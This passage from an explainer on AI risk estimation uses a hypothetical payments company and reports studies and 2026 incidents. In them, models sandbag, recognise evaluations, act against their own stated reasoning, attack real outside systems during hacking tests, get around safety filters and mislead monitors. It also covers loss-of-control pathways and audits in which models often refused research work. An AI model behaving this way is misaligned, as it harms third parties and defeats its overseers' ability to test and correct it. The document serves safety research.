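| Misses it | Reveals it after one day | Fails | $400 million lost |
| Misses it | Reveals it after three days | Succeeds | Clean-up costs |
| Misses it | Reveals it after three days | Fails | $1.2 billion lost |

Only the last row reaches the threshold. The others matter because the company may experience them and because they show which safeguards have been working. The event tree also splits condition 9 into detection and recovery, which different teams probably handle.

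Analysts usually combine the methods, according to Touzet and colleagues. An event tree sets out the sequence, and a fault tree for each safeguard shows how that safeguard could fail.

### Testing whether each link is necessary

An analyst can imitate the toxicologists' blocking experiments on paper by asking, for each condition in the tree, whether the harm could happen without it.

Condition 1 fails this test where changes aren't reviewed. An agent that can release its own changes has no reviewer to fool, so it only needs to be able to write a harmful change, not to disguise it. Evidence that the agent is bad at hiding faults would therefore lower the estimated risk from sabotage that goes through review, but not from sabotage that bypasses it.

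This kind of error can undermine a whole safety case. DeepMind's argument relied on the claim that a misaligned model needs both stealth and awareness of its situation to cause severe harm. Its outside reviewers tested the claim by describing three accidents that begin with an employee's honest mistake. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access to systems close to live services. The agent changes settings, the automated checks pass, and a reviewer fails to notice that the changes make an outage more likely. An ordinary change in load then brings down cloud services that airlines, hospitals and payment processors depend on.

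The reviewers sorted the capabilities in each scenario into "necessary" and "helpful". In all three scenarios, stealth and situational awareness were helpful but not necessary. The coding accident required only the ability to write and modify code. The reviewers relied on judgement rather than measurement when they rated the scenarios moderately plausible without extra safeguards. But one credible counter-example is enough to refute a claim that a capability is necessary for harm, and real software accidents, such as those at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, make these scenarios easier to believe.

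### Pathways that begin with an earlier model

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also separates pathways that cause harm directly from precursor pathways, in which today's model weakens the defences that would have stopped a later model. A misaligned model might do this on purpose, since developers use AI to build and test some of the systems meant to restrain it.

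It can also happen without any misalignment. Teams start by using a model for documentation and simple tests. The model does well, so they give it more freedom and check its work less, until they no longer understand the code well enough to recognise a problem. The reviewers consider autonomy the only capability strictly necessary for this, and developers are deliberately building it.

At the payments company, this year's agent might remove refunds from the daily comparison because they keep causing false alarms. No money goes missing, and anyone who investigates the agent finds nothing wrong. If refunds come to $100 million a day and next year's agent mistakenly pays each one twice, the company loses $1 billion in ten days, and few customers will report the overpayment.

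A safety case that covers only the harm the current model could do before it is replaced would miss this pathway. The company can look for such pathways by checking, for each safeguard in its trees, whether the agent, or work that people have handed over to it, could change that safeguard.

### Chin's six catastrophic risks

The same approach is harder to apply when the harm extends far beyond one company. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six risks from hazard through event to consequence.

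| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model with relevant capabilities | Somebody releases a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | A model that can carry out cyberattacks | An attack | Damage to infrastructure, supply chains or international relations |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes weapons | Human extinction |
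| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-hungry data centres | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | An unstable international situation | Almost any trigger | Conflict and war |

In Chin's pathway to gradual loss of control, AI systems first become good at many kinds of work. Businesses adopt them widely, and people lose paid jobs. Eventually, people can no longer afford what they need to live and lose control over their own lives. Chin thinks this pathway would be difficult to control at the start because people want capable AI, so most of the protection would have to come later, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

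The necessity test reveals an implicit condition in this outline. Losing paid work makes people destitute only if they have no other adequate income, such as public benefits or a share of the profits. An argument about this risk would also need evidence about that condition.

Chin compares the pathway to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from US share values before prices rebounded, all in less than half an hour. Traders had been handing decisions over to algorithms for years before the crash. It is an example of slow adoption ending in sudden trouble, but because the market recovered quickly, it is weak evidence about a lasting loss of human autonomy.

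Chin presents each pathway as one possible scenario, without probabilities, and takes the one for sudden loss of control from a work of fiction. The mapping is therefore more useful for finding places to intervene than for judging how large the risks are. The format also fits some pathways less well. Chin found it hard to identify the hazard and the event for geopolitical risk, and no single event sets off the gradual loss of control.

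### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson, the safety engineer whose warning about persuasive safety cases appeared earlier, thinks these difficulties are more fundamental. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) argues that the starting point of a chain of events is arbitrary, because an analyst can always add an earlier cause. Before the Bhopal chemical disaster of 1984, managers had cut staff, postponed maintenance and removed refrigeration. A worker's omission during a pipe-washing job triggered the leak, but Leveson thinks something else would have triggered it if the worker had been more careful.

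Her more serious objection is that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. At a chemical reactor in England, programmers had set the control computer to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all the controls as they were. A catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As designed, it sounded the alarm and kept the flow low. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

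Something similar could happen at the payments company. Suppose engineers ask the agent to make payments more reliable, and it writes code that resends any payment that a bank has not confirmed within 30 seconds. On a busy day, the banks process the payments but confirm them late, so the code sends many of them twice. The extra traffic delays the confirmations further, which causes more double payments. The code and the banks' systems all meet their specifications, so an analyst who looked only for failures, errors and sabotage might miss this pathway.

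Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is a person or program that directs some other part of the system, based on what it takes the state of that part to be. Feedback keeps this picture up to date. The analysis has four steps, shown here for the payments company:

1. The analyst names the losses, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. One such state is that the company is paying out more than it owes.
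2. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. For every control action, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it or take it at the wrong time. Resending a payment is dangerous if the first one went through.
4. The analyst works out how that could happen. Here, the code treats a late confirmation as a failed payment.

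*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent inside an imagined AI company. One of the dangerous actions it identifies is issuing the stop order too late. The safety team might see the problem at once but have to wait for approval, or the warning might sit in a queue before reaching them. Either delay can happen without any component failing. The researchers decided against fault trees and event trees because they thought these methods depended too heavily on individual component failures and on a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

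These are good reasons to use STPA to look for pathways, but not to stop drawing them. STPA's fourth step already produces causal scenarios, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to trace pathways along which an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson says her model includes the traditional chain of failures and goes beyond it.

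The double payments fit easily into a fault tree. The code resends unconfirmed payments, the banks sometimes confirm late, nothing detects repeats, and losses pass $1 billion before anyone stops them. An AND gate can join these conditions even though none is a failure.

Trees are less suited to representing feedback and gradual change. Each double payment makes the next more likely, so one fixed probability would be misleading. Carlucci and colleagues also describe a company where exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the amount of code grows faster than the time reviewers have to check it. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken several controls. After months of such changes, a tree's probabilities could be wrong even if its branches are still right.

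### Routes that nobody has listed

No list of imagined pathways can prove that there are no others, whether it has the six branches of the payments example or the eight pathways in Anthropic's risk reports. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where an experienced team carried out a HAZOP study, a structured review of how conditions in a plant could deviate from its design. The team produced 436 actions but missed that a gas supply valve had to close when one unit shut down, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team using another method, STPA, was less than half the size and unaware of the fire, but found the problem with only information from before the plant opened. Leveson developed STPA and this was only one plant, so the result is modest evidence that STPA is the better method, and stronger evidence that a long list reviewed by experts can still be incomplete.

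DeepMind's reviewers advise outside reviewers to draw up their own list of pathways and compare it with the developer's. They also recommend that team members work alone before talking to each other, so that the first ideas don't influence everyone else's. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different lists from the same material, and present their own results as candidates.

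The overlap between two reviewers' lists gives a rough idea of how many pathways both have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 pathways, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's pathways, so if the reviewers worked independently and every pathway was equally easy to find, the 15 are probably about half of the total. That suggests a total of 30 pathways, of which the reviewers together found 25. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

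Incident records can reveal routes that nobody imagined, but only if they reach the people drawing the pathways. Before the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, designers and operators believed that a chemical used to warm the reactors could not react with the catalyst. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over time. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell sites without causing an explosion. Leveson leaves open whether the people at Moerdijk never heard about these incidents or thought they didn't apply to them.

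Some safeguards work even against pathways that nobody has listed. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, but can prevent whole classes of them, for example by replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one. The payments company could halt all settlement whenever its total payments exceed what it owes by $200 million. That would limit losses from double payments, whatever their cause. It would not catch money sent to the wrong account, because the total would still be correct.

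The risk estimate should include a separate term for routes that are not on the list. Suppose that 34 of the company's last 40 serious faults arose by routes it had already listed, and six did not. If the listed routes now have a combined probability of 100 in 100,000 a year, the same ratio would add about 18 in 100,000 for unlisted ones. This could easily be too low, since the company has no experience of catastrophes and its list may cover them less well than ordinary faults.

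The estimate for unlisted routes should not shrink just because the company learns more about the listed ones. If further tests lowered the estimate for the listed routes to 10 in 100,000, the total would be 28 in 100,000, and unlisted routes would account for almost two-thirds of it. The company might then gain more from hourly comparisons than from another test of the agent, because the comparisons would limit losses from many routes nobody has thought of.

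## Weighing the evidence for a single link

The payments company's tree is a list of conditions, such as whether the agent would try to sabotage the code. Suppose the company pays for an alignment audit, in which evaluators put a model into staged situations and look for bad behaviour, and the agent never misdirects a payment. How far that result should lower the company's estimate depends on three questions:

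- Does the test measure the right thing? The agent might have left the money alone only because it couldn't work out how to take it. The result would then concern capability, not propensity.
- Is the result robust? It should survive a rewording of the instructions, a fresh set of runs and a different team of evaluators.
- Does it carry over to deployment? The real agent will work for weeks on live code, and perhaps meet obstacles that nobody staged in the audit.

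### Capability

Much of the evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model may fail a task only because it lacked a tool, had too little time or was given an unclear instruction. Before concluding that a model can't do something, evaluators therefore try better tools, longer runs, more attempts and sometimes extra training, which they call elicitation.

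The number of attempts can greatly affect the estimate. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100. The 87% figure is the relevant one if failures have no consequences for the agent, but 2% is closer to the truth if a reviewer who caught the first bad change would take the agent off the project.

Many tests leave out the consequences of being detected. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on simulated networks without active defences. The tests did not penalise the model for actions that would have triggered alerts, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. A capability test can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it.

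A model might also fail a test on purpose. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a system with very dangerous hacking skills that deliberately underperforms and so receives a "medium risk" rating. Better tools don't help if the model isn't trying, but training may. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good worked examples often brought the skill back. This method may be less reliable when nobody can supply good examples, which is likely once a model is better at the task than its testers.

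A controlled trial of "uplift", the improvement that a model brings, is the most direct way to measure what a person and a model can do together in misuse. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks related to work with viruses, either with AI models or with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

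This trial measured whether models help people do laboratory work much more directly than a biology quiz does, because participants had to do the work at a bench. Its main result is less robust, because so few people finished that a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the completion rate about seven times in ten. The result also carries over poorly to the end of 2026, since models have improved greatly, and to people with laboratory training, who might make better use of the models' advice. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence about other people.

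### Propensity

Evidence about propensity comes from audits, records of ordinary use, and incidents. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but frequent refusals to do the work. A refusal shows little about what the model would have done if it had accepted. UK AISI also recognises that a model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success. If so, a more capable successor with the same aims might attempt sabotage where the tested model did not.

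Anthropic (2026) searched for serious misbehaviour in simulations with models from six developers. Like the "at all costs" experiments, this kind of search can show that a behaviour exists but not how common it is.

Both approaches are vulnerable to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but not all of it appears there. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools that inspect a model's internal activity indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. A model's statements to its user can reveal even less. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way, UK AISI found a mismatch between its reasoning and its actions 65% of the time, compared with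 5% to 8% for two earlier models.

Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial setting. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, a later model, worked around safety filters or broken permission checks. But records contain only what somebody noticed, and they depend on what the model had the opportunity to do. If an agent has just received access to the settlement code, two years without recorded incidents before then would be poor evidence about what it will do with that access.

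### The cyber-evaluation incidents of 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluators had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, in order to measure the models' full ability. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5's actions affected real people and organisations. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic separately found four incidents in its own hacking tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

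Tests of Mythos 5 before its release had given little warning. Anthropic had judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model, and better aligned than that of other developers' models, though it noted some reckless actions. The company had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Whether the incidents are evidence of a bad propensity depends on why the models acted, since a model might honestly mistake a real target for part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the company's cases as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in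 ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

UK AISI reached a similar view of Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run in a simulation. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, stating or suggesting that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, even though, when asked separately, it generally answered that this would harm a real person. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. A model's answers about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of how it will act in the middle of a long task.

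Neither organisation found signs that the model was pursuing any goal beyond completing the exercise. So for the payments company, the incidents are weak evidence about theft, but stronger evidence that an agent might get around a restriction that keeps it from finishing a job. This could happen during routine work, and the company's tree has no branch for it.

The rate of this behaviour is less certain than its existence. If the 43 runs were a random sample, seeing it in nine of them would be compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online. Faulty instructions contributed too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions for ten Mythos 5 runs had put the intended route off limits, and that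 the model tried to attack that route in seven of them. UK AISI says that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in some runs with correct instructions.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, with several runs of each, to find out how widespread the problem was. They counted how often a model attempted a full attack on someone outside the exercise. When a model stopped short of that, they read its reasoning to see why.

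| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted a full attack | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
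| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros at the bottom have different meanings. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's zero therefore partly reflects capability and opportunity, and it might not last if the obstacles disappeared. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's text limit before the exercise ended.

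Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about why. Anthropic thinks the improvement probably comes from changes to its training, and found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. UK AISI says it cannot tell whether the improvement comes from better alignment or greater awareness of being evaluated. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did this much more often.

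The two positions are closer than they sound, because Anthropic is also cautious about its results. In its own simulated copy of one incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Test awareness can bias results in either direction, because a model could act more recklessly than it would in reality if it recognises a simulation, and more carefully if it recognises an alignment test. The same two newer models attempted a full attack in 1% or less of UK AISI's runs. The tests counted different things, but such a large gap is a reason not to assume that either rate would hold in deployment. The evidence supports only a ranking, in which Mythos 5 is clearly worse than its successors under test conditions.

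Newer models do not always behave better. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found a higher rate of attack activity in Astra than in the two earlier OpenAI models. This rate is hard to interpret, however, because in 89% of runs Astra wrote that its tool results were made up.

### Opportunity

Evidence about opportunity comes mostly from records of permissions, network settings, who can use the model, and the value of the systems it can reach. It doesn't require guesses about what the model wants. If engineers log in as the agent, try to edit the settlement code and fail, they have shown that this account could not edit the code directly that day.

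The most common mistake is to rely on the intended setup instead of the actual one. In all four of Anthropic's own incidents, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. An evaluator who read only the instructions would have put the access factor close to zero when it was actually one. UK AISI made a different mistake. It knew that internet access was open and had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

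Indirect access is easy to miss. The payments company's agent might be unable to edit the settlement code but able to edit a currency-conversion program that the code relies on. Since an agent may also look for ways around a restriction, engineers should test the restriction by having a person or model try to get around it.

After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes changes made before most testing resumed, including tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of evaluations. Controls like these are good evidence about a model's opportunity to cause harm, whatever its propensity, as long as someone keeps checking that they work.

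### Oversight

To test oversight, a company can plant harmless examples of bad changes among ordinary work and count how many its reviewers and monitors catch. Suppose the payments company plants 40 and its reviewers miss two. The miss rate is 5%, but with so few examples the true rate could easily be as high as 17%. The miss rate for real sabotage could be higher still if the planted changes were easier to spot, or if the reviewers knew they were being tested and read more carefully than usual.

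Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. Its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A second set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The faulty reasoning that let the model go ahead would also have made the monitor fail, which is the kind of shared cause that undermined the skin tests. The good results are also somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, since the company already knew about these incidents and future ones may look different.

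Real incidents also test oversight, including parts that nobody planned to test. UK AISI stopped all runs within an hour of its first alert, but some of the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. In the payments company's event tree, a three-day delay was enough to take the loss past $1 billion. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring rather than from anything built to watch the exercise, and an outsider's caution stopped the most serious attempt.

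### From a clean audit to a probability

Bayes' rule determines how much a test result should change an estimate. Suppose that before any audit the company estimates a 20% chance that its agent would attempt sabotage if a good opportunity arose. (This differs from the yearly probability of an attempt used earlier, because a good opportunity may not arise every year.) An agent that would attempt sabotage has a 40% chance of a clean audit, because it may hide its intentions or the audit may not tempt it in the right way. An agent that would not has a 95% chance rather than 100%, because evaluators occasionally raise false alarms. All these numbers are invented.

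Imagine 1,000 agents like this one. Of the 200 that would try, 80 get a clean audit. Of the 800 that would not, 760 do. A clean result therefore leaves 840 candidates, of which 80 would try:

$$P(\text{would try} \mid \text{clean audit}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.08}{0.84} \approx 9.5\%$$

The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the claim that the agent would not try, the ratio given no alarm is 0.95 divided by 0.4, or about 2.4. An alarm would have been much stronger evidence that the agent would try. Its probability is 0.6 if the agent would try and 0.05 if it would not, a ratio of 12, so it would have raised the probability that the agent would try from 20% to 75%.

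The 0.4 matters most and is the hardest to know. If the agent usually recognised audits and behaved well in them, the figure might be 0.9, and a clean result would lower the estimate only from 20% to 19%. A blind trial on models with planted flaws could supply a better figure. Without such data, the numbers are judgements. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applied this kind of reasoning to a developer's tests. The two reviewers who did it valued having to ask what each result would look like if the claim were false, but did not find the outputs directly useful.

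### When a second clean audit helps, and when it hurts

Suppose a second audit has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent. Another clean result then reduces the company's estimate from 9.5% to about 4.2%.

Now suppose the second team reuses the first team's scenarios, so that every agent gets the same result both times. The second result is predictable from the first, so it adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 9.5%. Most pairs of audits probably fall between these cases. A second audit that inspects the model's internal activity is likely to add more than another set of staged temptations, because it is less likely to be wrong for the same reason as the first.

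A second piece of favourable evidence can lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, modelled a safety argument with two "legs", one based on testing the software and the other on verifying it against its specification. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. But for some values in their model, adding an entirely favourable second leg left less confidence than the first leg alone. They took no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

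The payments example shows how it could happen. Suppose that the agents that fool the first audit do so because they can recognise any audit, so they always pass the second as well. False alarms about harmless agents, by contrast, are bad luck and strike independently 5% of the time. Once the first audit is clean, the probability of a second clean result is 1 for a dangerous agent and 0.95 for a harmless one. The good news is now slightly more typical of the dangerous agent:

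$$\frac{0.095 \times 1}{0.095 \times 1 + 0.905 \times 0.95} \approx 10\%$$

One clean audit raises the estimate only from 9.5% to 10%, but eleven in a row would raise it to about 15%. A harmless agent should have set off an occasional false alarm, so a perfect record begins to suggest that the agent recognises the audits and behaves well for them. The company would learn more from an audit the agent cannot recognise than from a twelfth of the same type.

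### What 300 clean runs rule out

Many propensity results take the form of a count: the evaluators ran the model 300 times and saw nothing bad. The "rule of three" converts such a count into an upper limit. If each run has the same probability p of a bad act, and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean streak would have only a 5% chance:

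$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1% per run. At that rate, 1,000 uses would almost certainly include at least one bad act, and the expected number would be ten. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The company would need about 28,000 clean runs to bring the bound low enough that 1,000 uses would carry at most a 10% chance of a bad act.

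Opus 5.5's zero in UK AISI's simulations came from 300 runs, which gives a simple bound of 1%. But those runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times. If the model always behaved the same way when a scenario was repeated, there were only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to 3%. The bound also rises if evaluators miss some bad acts. If they notice only half, 300 apparently clean runs support a bound of about 2%.

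The rule also assumes that the tested runs are a fair sample of later use. UK AISI thinks it possible that Opus 5.5 held back because it recognised an alignment test. If so, even 28,000 runs of the same kind without an attack would put no upper limit on how often it would attack when it saw no sign of a test.

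## Combining the links into one estimate of risk

The directors of the payments company want a single estimate of the risk of sabotage in the coming year. Four teams have each studied one link of the pathway, and each estimates a 10% chance for its link. The four links are that the agent can write a well-disguised harmful change, that it attempts sabotage, that it has sufficient access, and that a harmful change gets past review and goes undetected until the damage is done.

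Multiplying the four figures gives one in 10,000. But the chain rule requires the probability of each link after the first to be conditional on the earlier links, and separate teams tend not to estimate that. The review team, for instance, estimated how often the reviewers fail in general, not how often they fail against a capable agent trying to fool them.

Balesni and colleagues break the risk into a chain of three terms: the AI can scheme, it will scheme if it can, and an unacceptable outcome follows if it does. This makes the problem easier to see, because they match each type of safety argument to the term it would lower. Evidence that the model lacks the necessary reasoning and awareness of its situation lowers "can scheme". Evidence that testing would have caught a schemer, or that training was unlikely to produce one, lowers "will scheme". The last term is low if the model couldn't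 do serious harm even with nobody trying to stop it, or if the controls would hold against a model that was trying to subvert them.

Suppose a developer uses capability tests to argue both that a model is too weak to scheme and that it is too weak to do much harm. The estimate of harm has to apply to a model that does scheme. But if the model schemes, the tests were wrong about its ability to scheme, and they may well be wrong about its ability to do harm too. The developer therefore can't simply multiply the two estimates.

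### What the separate figures guarantee

If 10,000 companies had exactly the same evidence as the payments company, the agent would have the ability in 1,000 of them, would make an attempt in 1,000, and so on for access and review. If the links are independent, all four would hold in just one company. But all four could hold in the same 1,000 companies, and then the harm would happen in 10% of all the companies. It's also possible that all four wouldn't hold in any company.

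These extremes are known as the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ P(A)+P(B)+P(C)+P(D)-3\bigr) \;\le\; P(A,B,C,D) \;\le\; \min\bigl(P(A),P(B),P(C),P(D)\bigr)$$

The upper bound is correct because A holds whenever all four links hold, so the combination can't be more probable than A alone. The same is true of B, C and D.

For the lower bound, start from the cases in which at least one link fails. Their probability is at most the sum of the four separate probabilities of failure, since that sum counts any case with several failures more than once. Therefore

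$$P(A,B,C,D) \;\ge\; 1-\bigl[(1-P(A))+(1-P(B))+(1-P(C))+(1-P(D))\bigr]$$

which simplifies to the sum of the four probabilities minus 3. With four links at 10%, that is 0.4 − 3, which is negative, so the lower bound is zero. The teams' figures alone therefore guarantee only that the risk is at most 10%, which is a thousand times the product.

The true risk can be lower than the product of the links' probabilities. A company that discovers its agent is very capable may cut the agent's permissions, in which case ability and access rarely occur together. It would be a mistake to count on this, though, because the links also share the same agent, the same staff and often the same tests.

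The upper bound is the probability of the least likely link. If engineers could show that the chance of sufficient access was one in 1,000, the chance of the whole pathway would be at most one in 1,000, however the links were related. Knowing only some of the relationships between links can also lower the bound. If access is independent of the other three links, the bound falls from 10% to 1% (10% of 10%).

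### One fact behind several links

Suppose all four teams used the agent itself in their tests. They asked it to write hidden faults, tempted it to misdirect money, and told it to try to get around its permissions. The review team then planted the faults the agent wrote among ordinary changes to see whether the reviewers caught them. If the agent recognised these tests and held back, all four results would look too good.

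Say there is a 5% chance that this happened, and that each link then has a probability of 80%. For the average to remain at 10%, each link must have a probability of about 6.3% if the tests are sound, because 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.063 ≈ 0.1. If the links are otherwise independent, the total is

$$0.05 \times 0.8^4 + 0.95 \times 0.063^4 \approx 0.0205 + 0.00002 \approx 2\%$$

This is about 200 times the figure that assumes independence, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the tests are misleading. Misleading tests would affect the estimates for different links at once, whereas a blind spot shared by repeated audits of one link affects only the estimate for that link.

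The chain rule gives the same answer with the correct conditional probabilities of 10%, 36%, 72% and 79%. These probabilities increase because each link that turns out to hold is evidence that the tests are misleading. Once the company learns that the agent has the ability, the chance that the tests are misleading rises from 5% to 40%, and an attempt becomes much more likely.

The total is sensitive to both guesses about the shared cause:

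| Chance that the tests mislead | Each link if they do | Each link if they don't | All four links hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not applicable | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 80% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 80% | 6.3% | 2% |
| 10% | 80% | 2.2% | 4% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% |

Each team's 10% is correct in every row, so checking the figures one at a time would not show which row describes the company. The bottom row reaches the upper Fréchet bound.

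The company can lower the total without lowering any single estimate. If the access team had based its 10% on permission records instead of the agent's attempts, the shared cause would no longer affect that link. The total would be 0.1 × (0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.063³), or about 0.26%, one-eighth of the earlier total. The company should therefore consider how a test could go wrong, as well as how accurate it is, when deciding which one to pay for next.

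### A setting that disabled two safeguards

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a real example of a shared cause. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to block content that could help someone make a biological weapon, and it normally logs what they flag. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting intended only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

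An analyst could easily have treated the filter and the later review as independent safeguards. If the filter missed 5% of harmful requests and the review missed 10% of those (both invented figures), only 0.5% would get past both. A 1% chance that some setting turns off both would triple that figure to about 1.5%. Neither the filter nor the review of its flags ever covered the contractors' traffic.

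Access was a weak link on the same platforms. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out people seeking such weapons. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have been hired before April 2026.

When Anthropic found the gap, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 of the remaining 440 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that the gap led to little harm, although it depends on how well Claude Sonnet 5 detected dangerous content.

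The gap also led Anthropic to revise its February estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", because its report that month had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company now also thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely to exist. That seems right, since a fault that stops the logging also removes the records in which someone would have noticed it.

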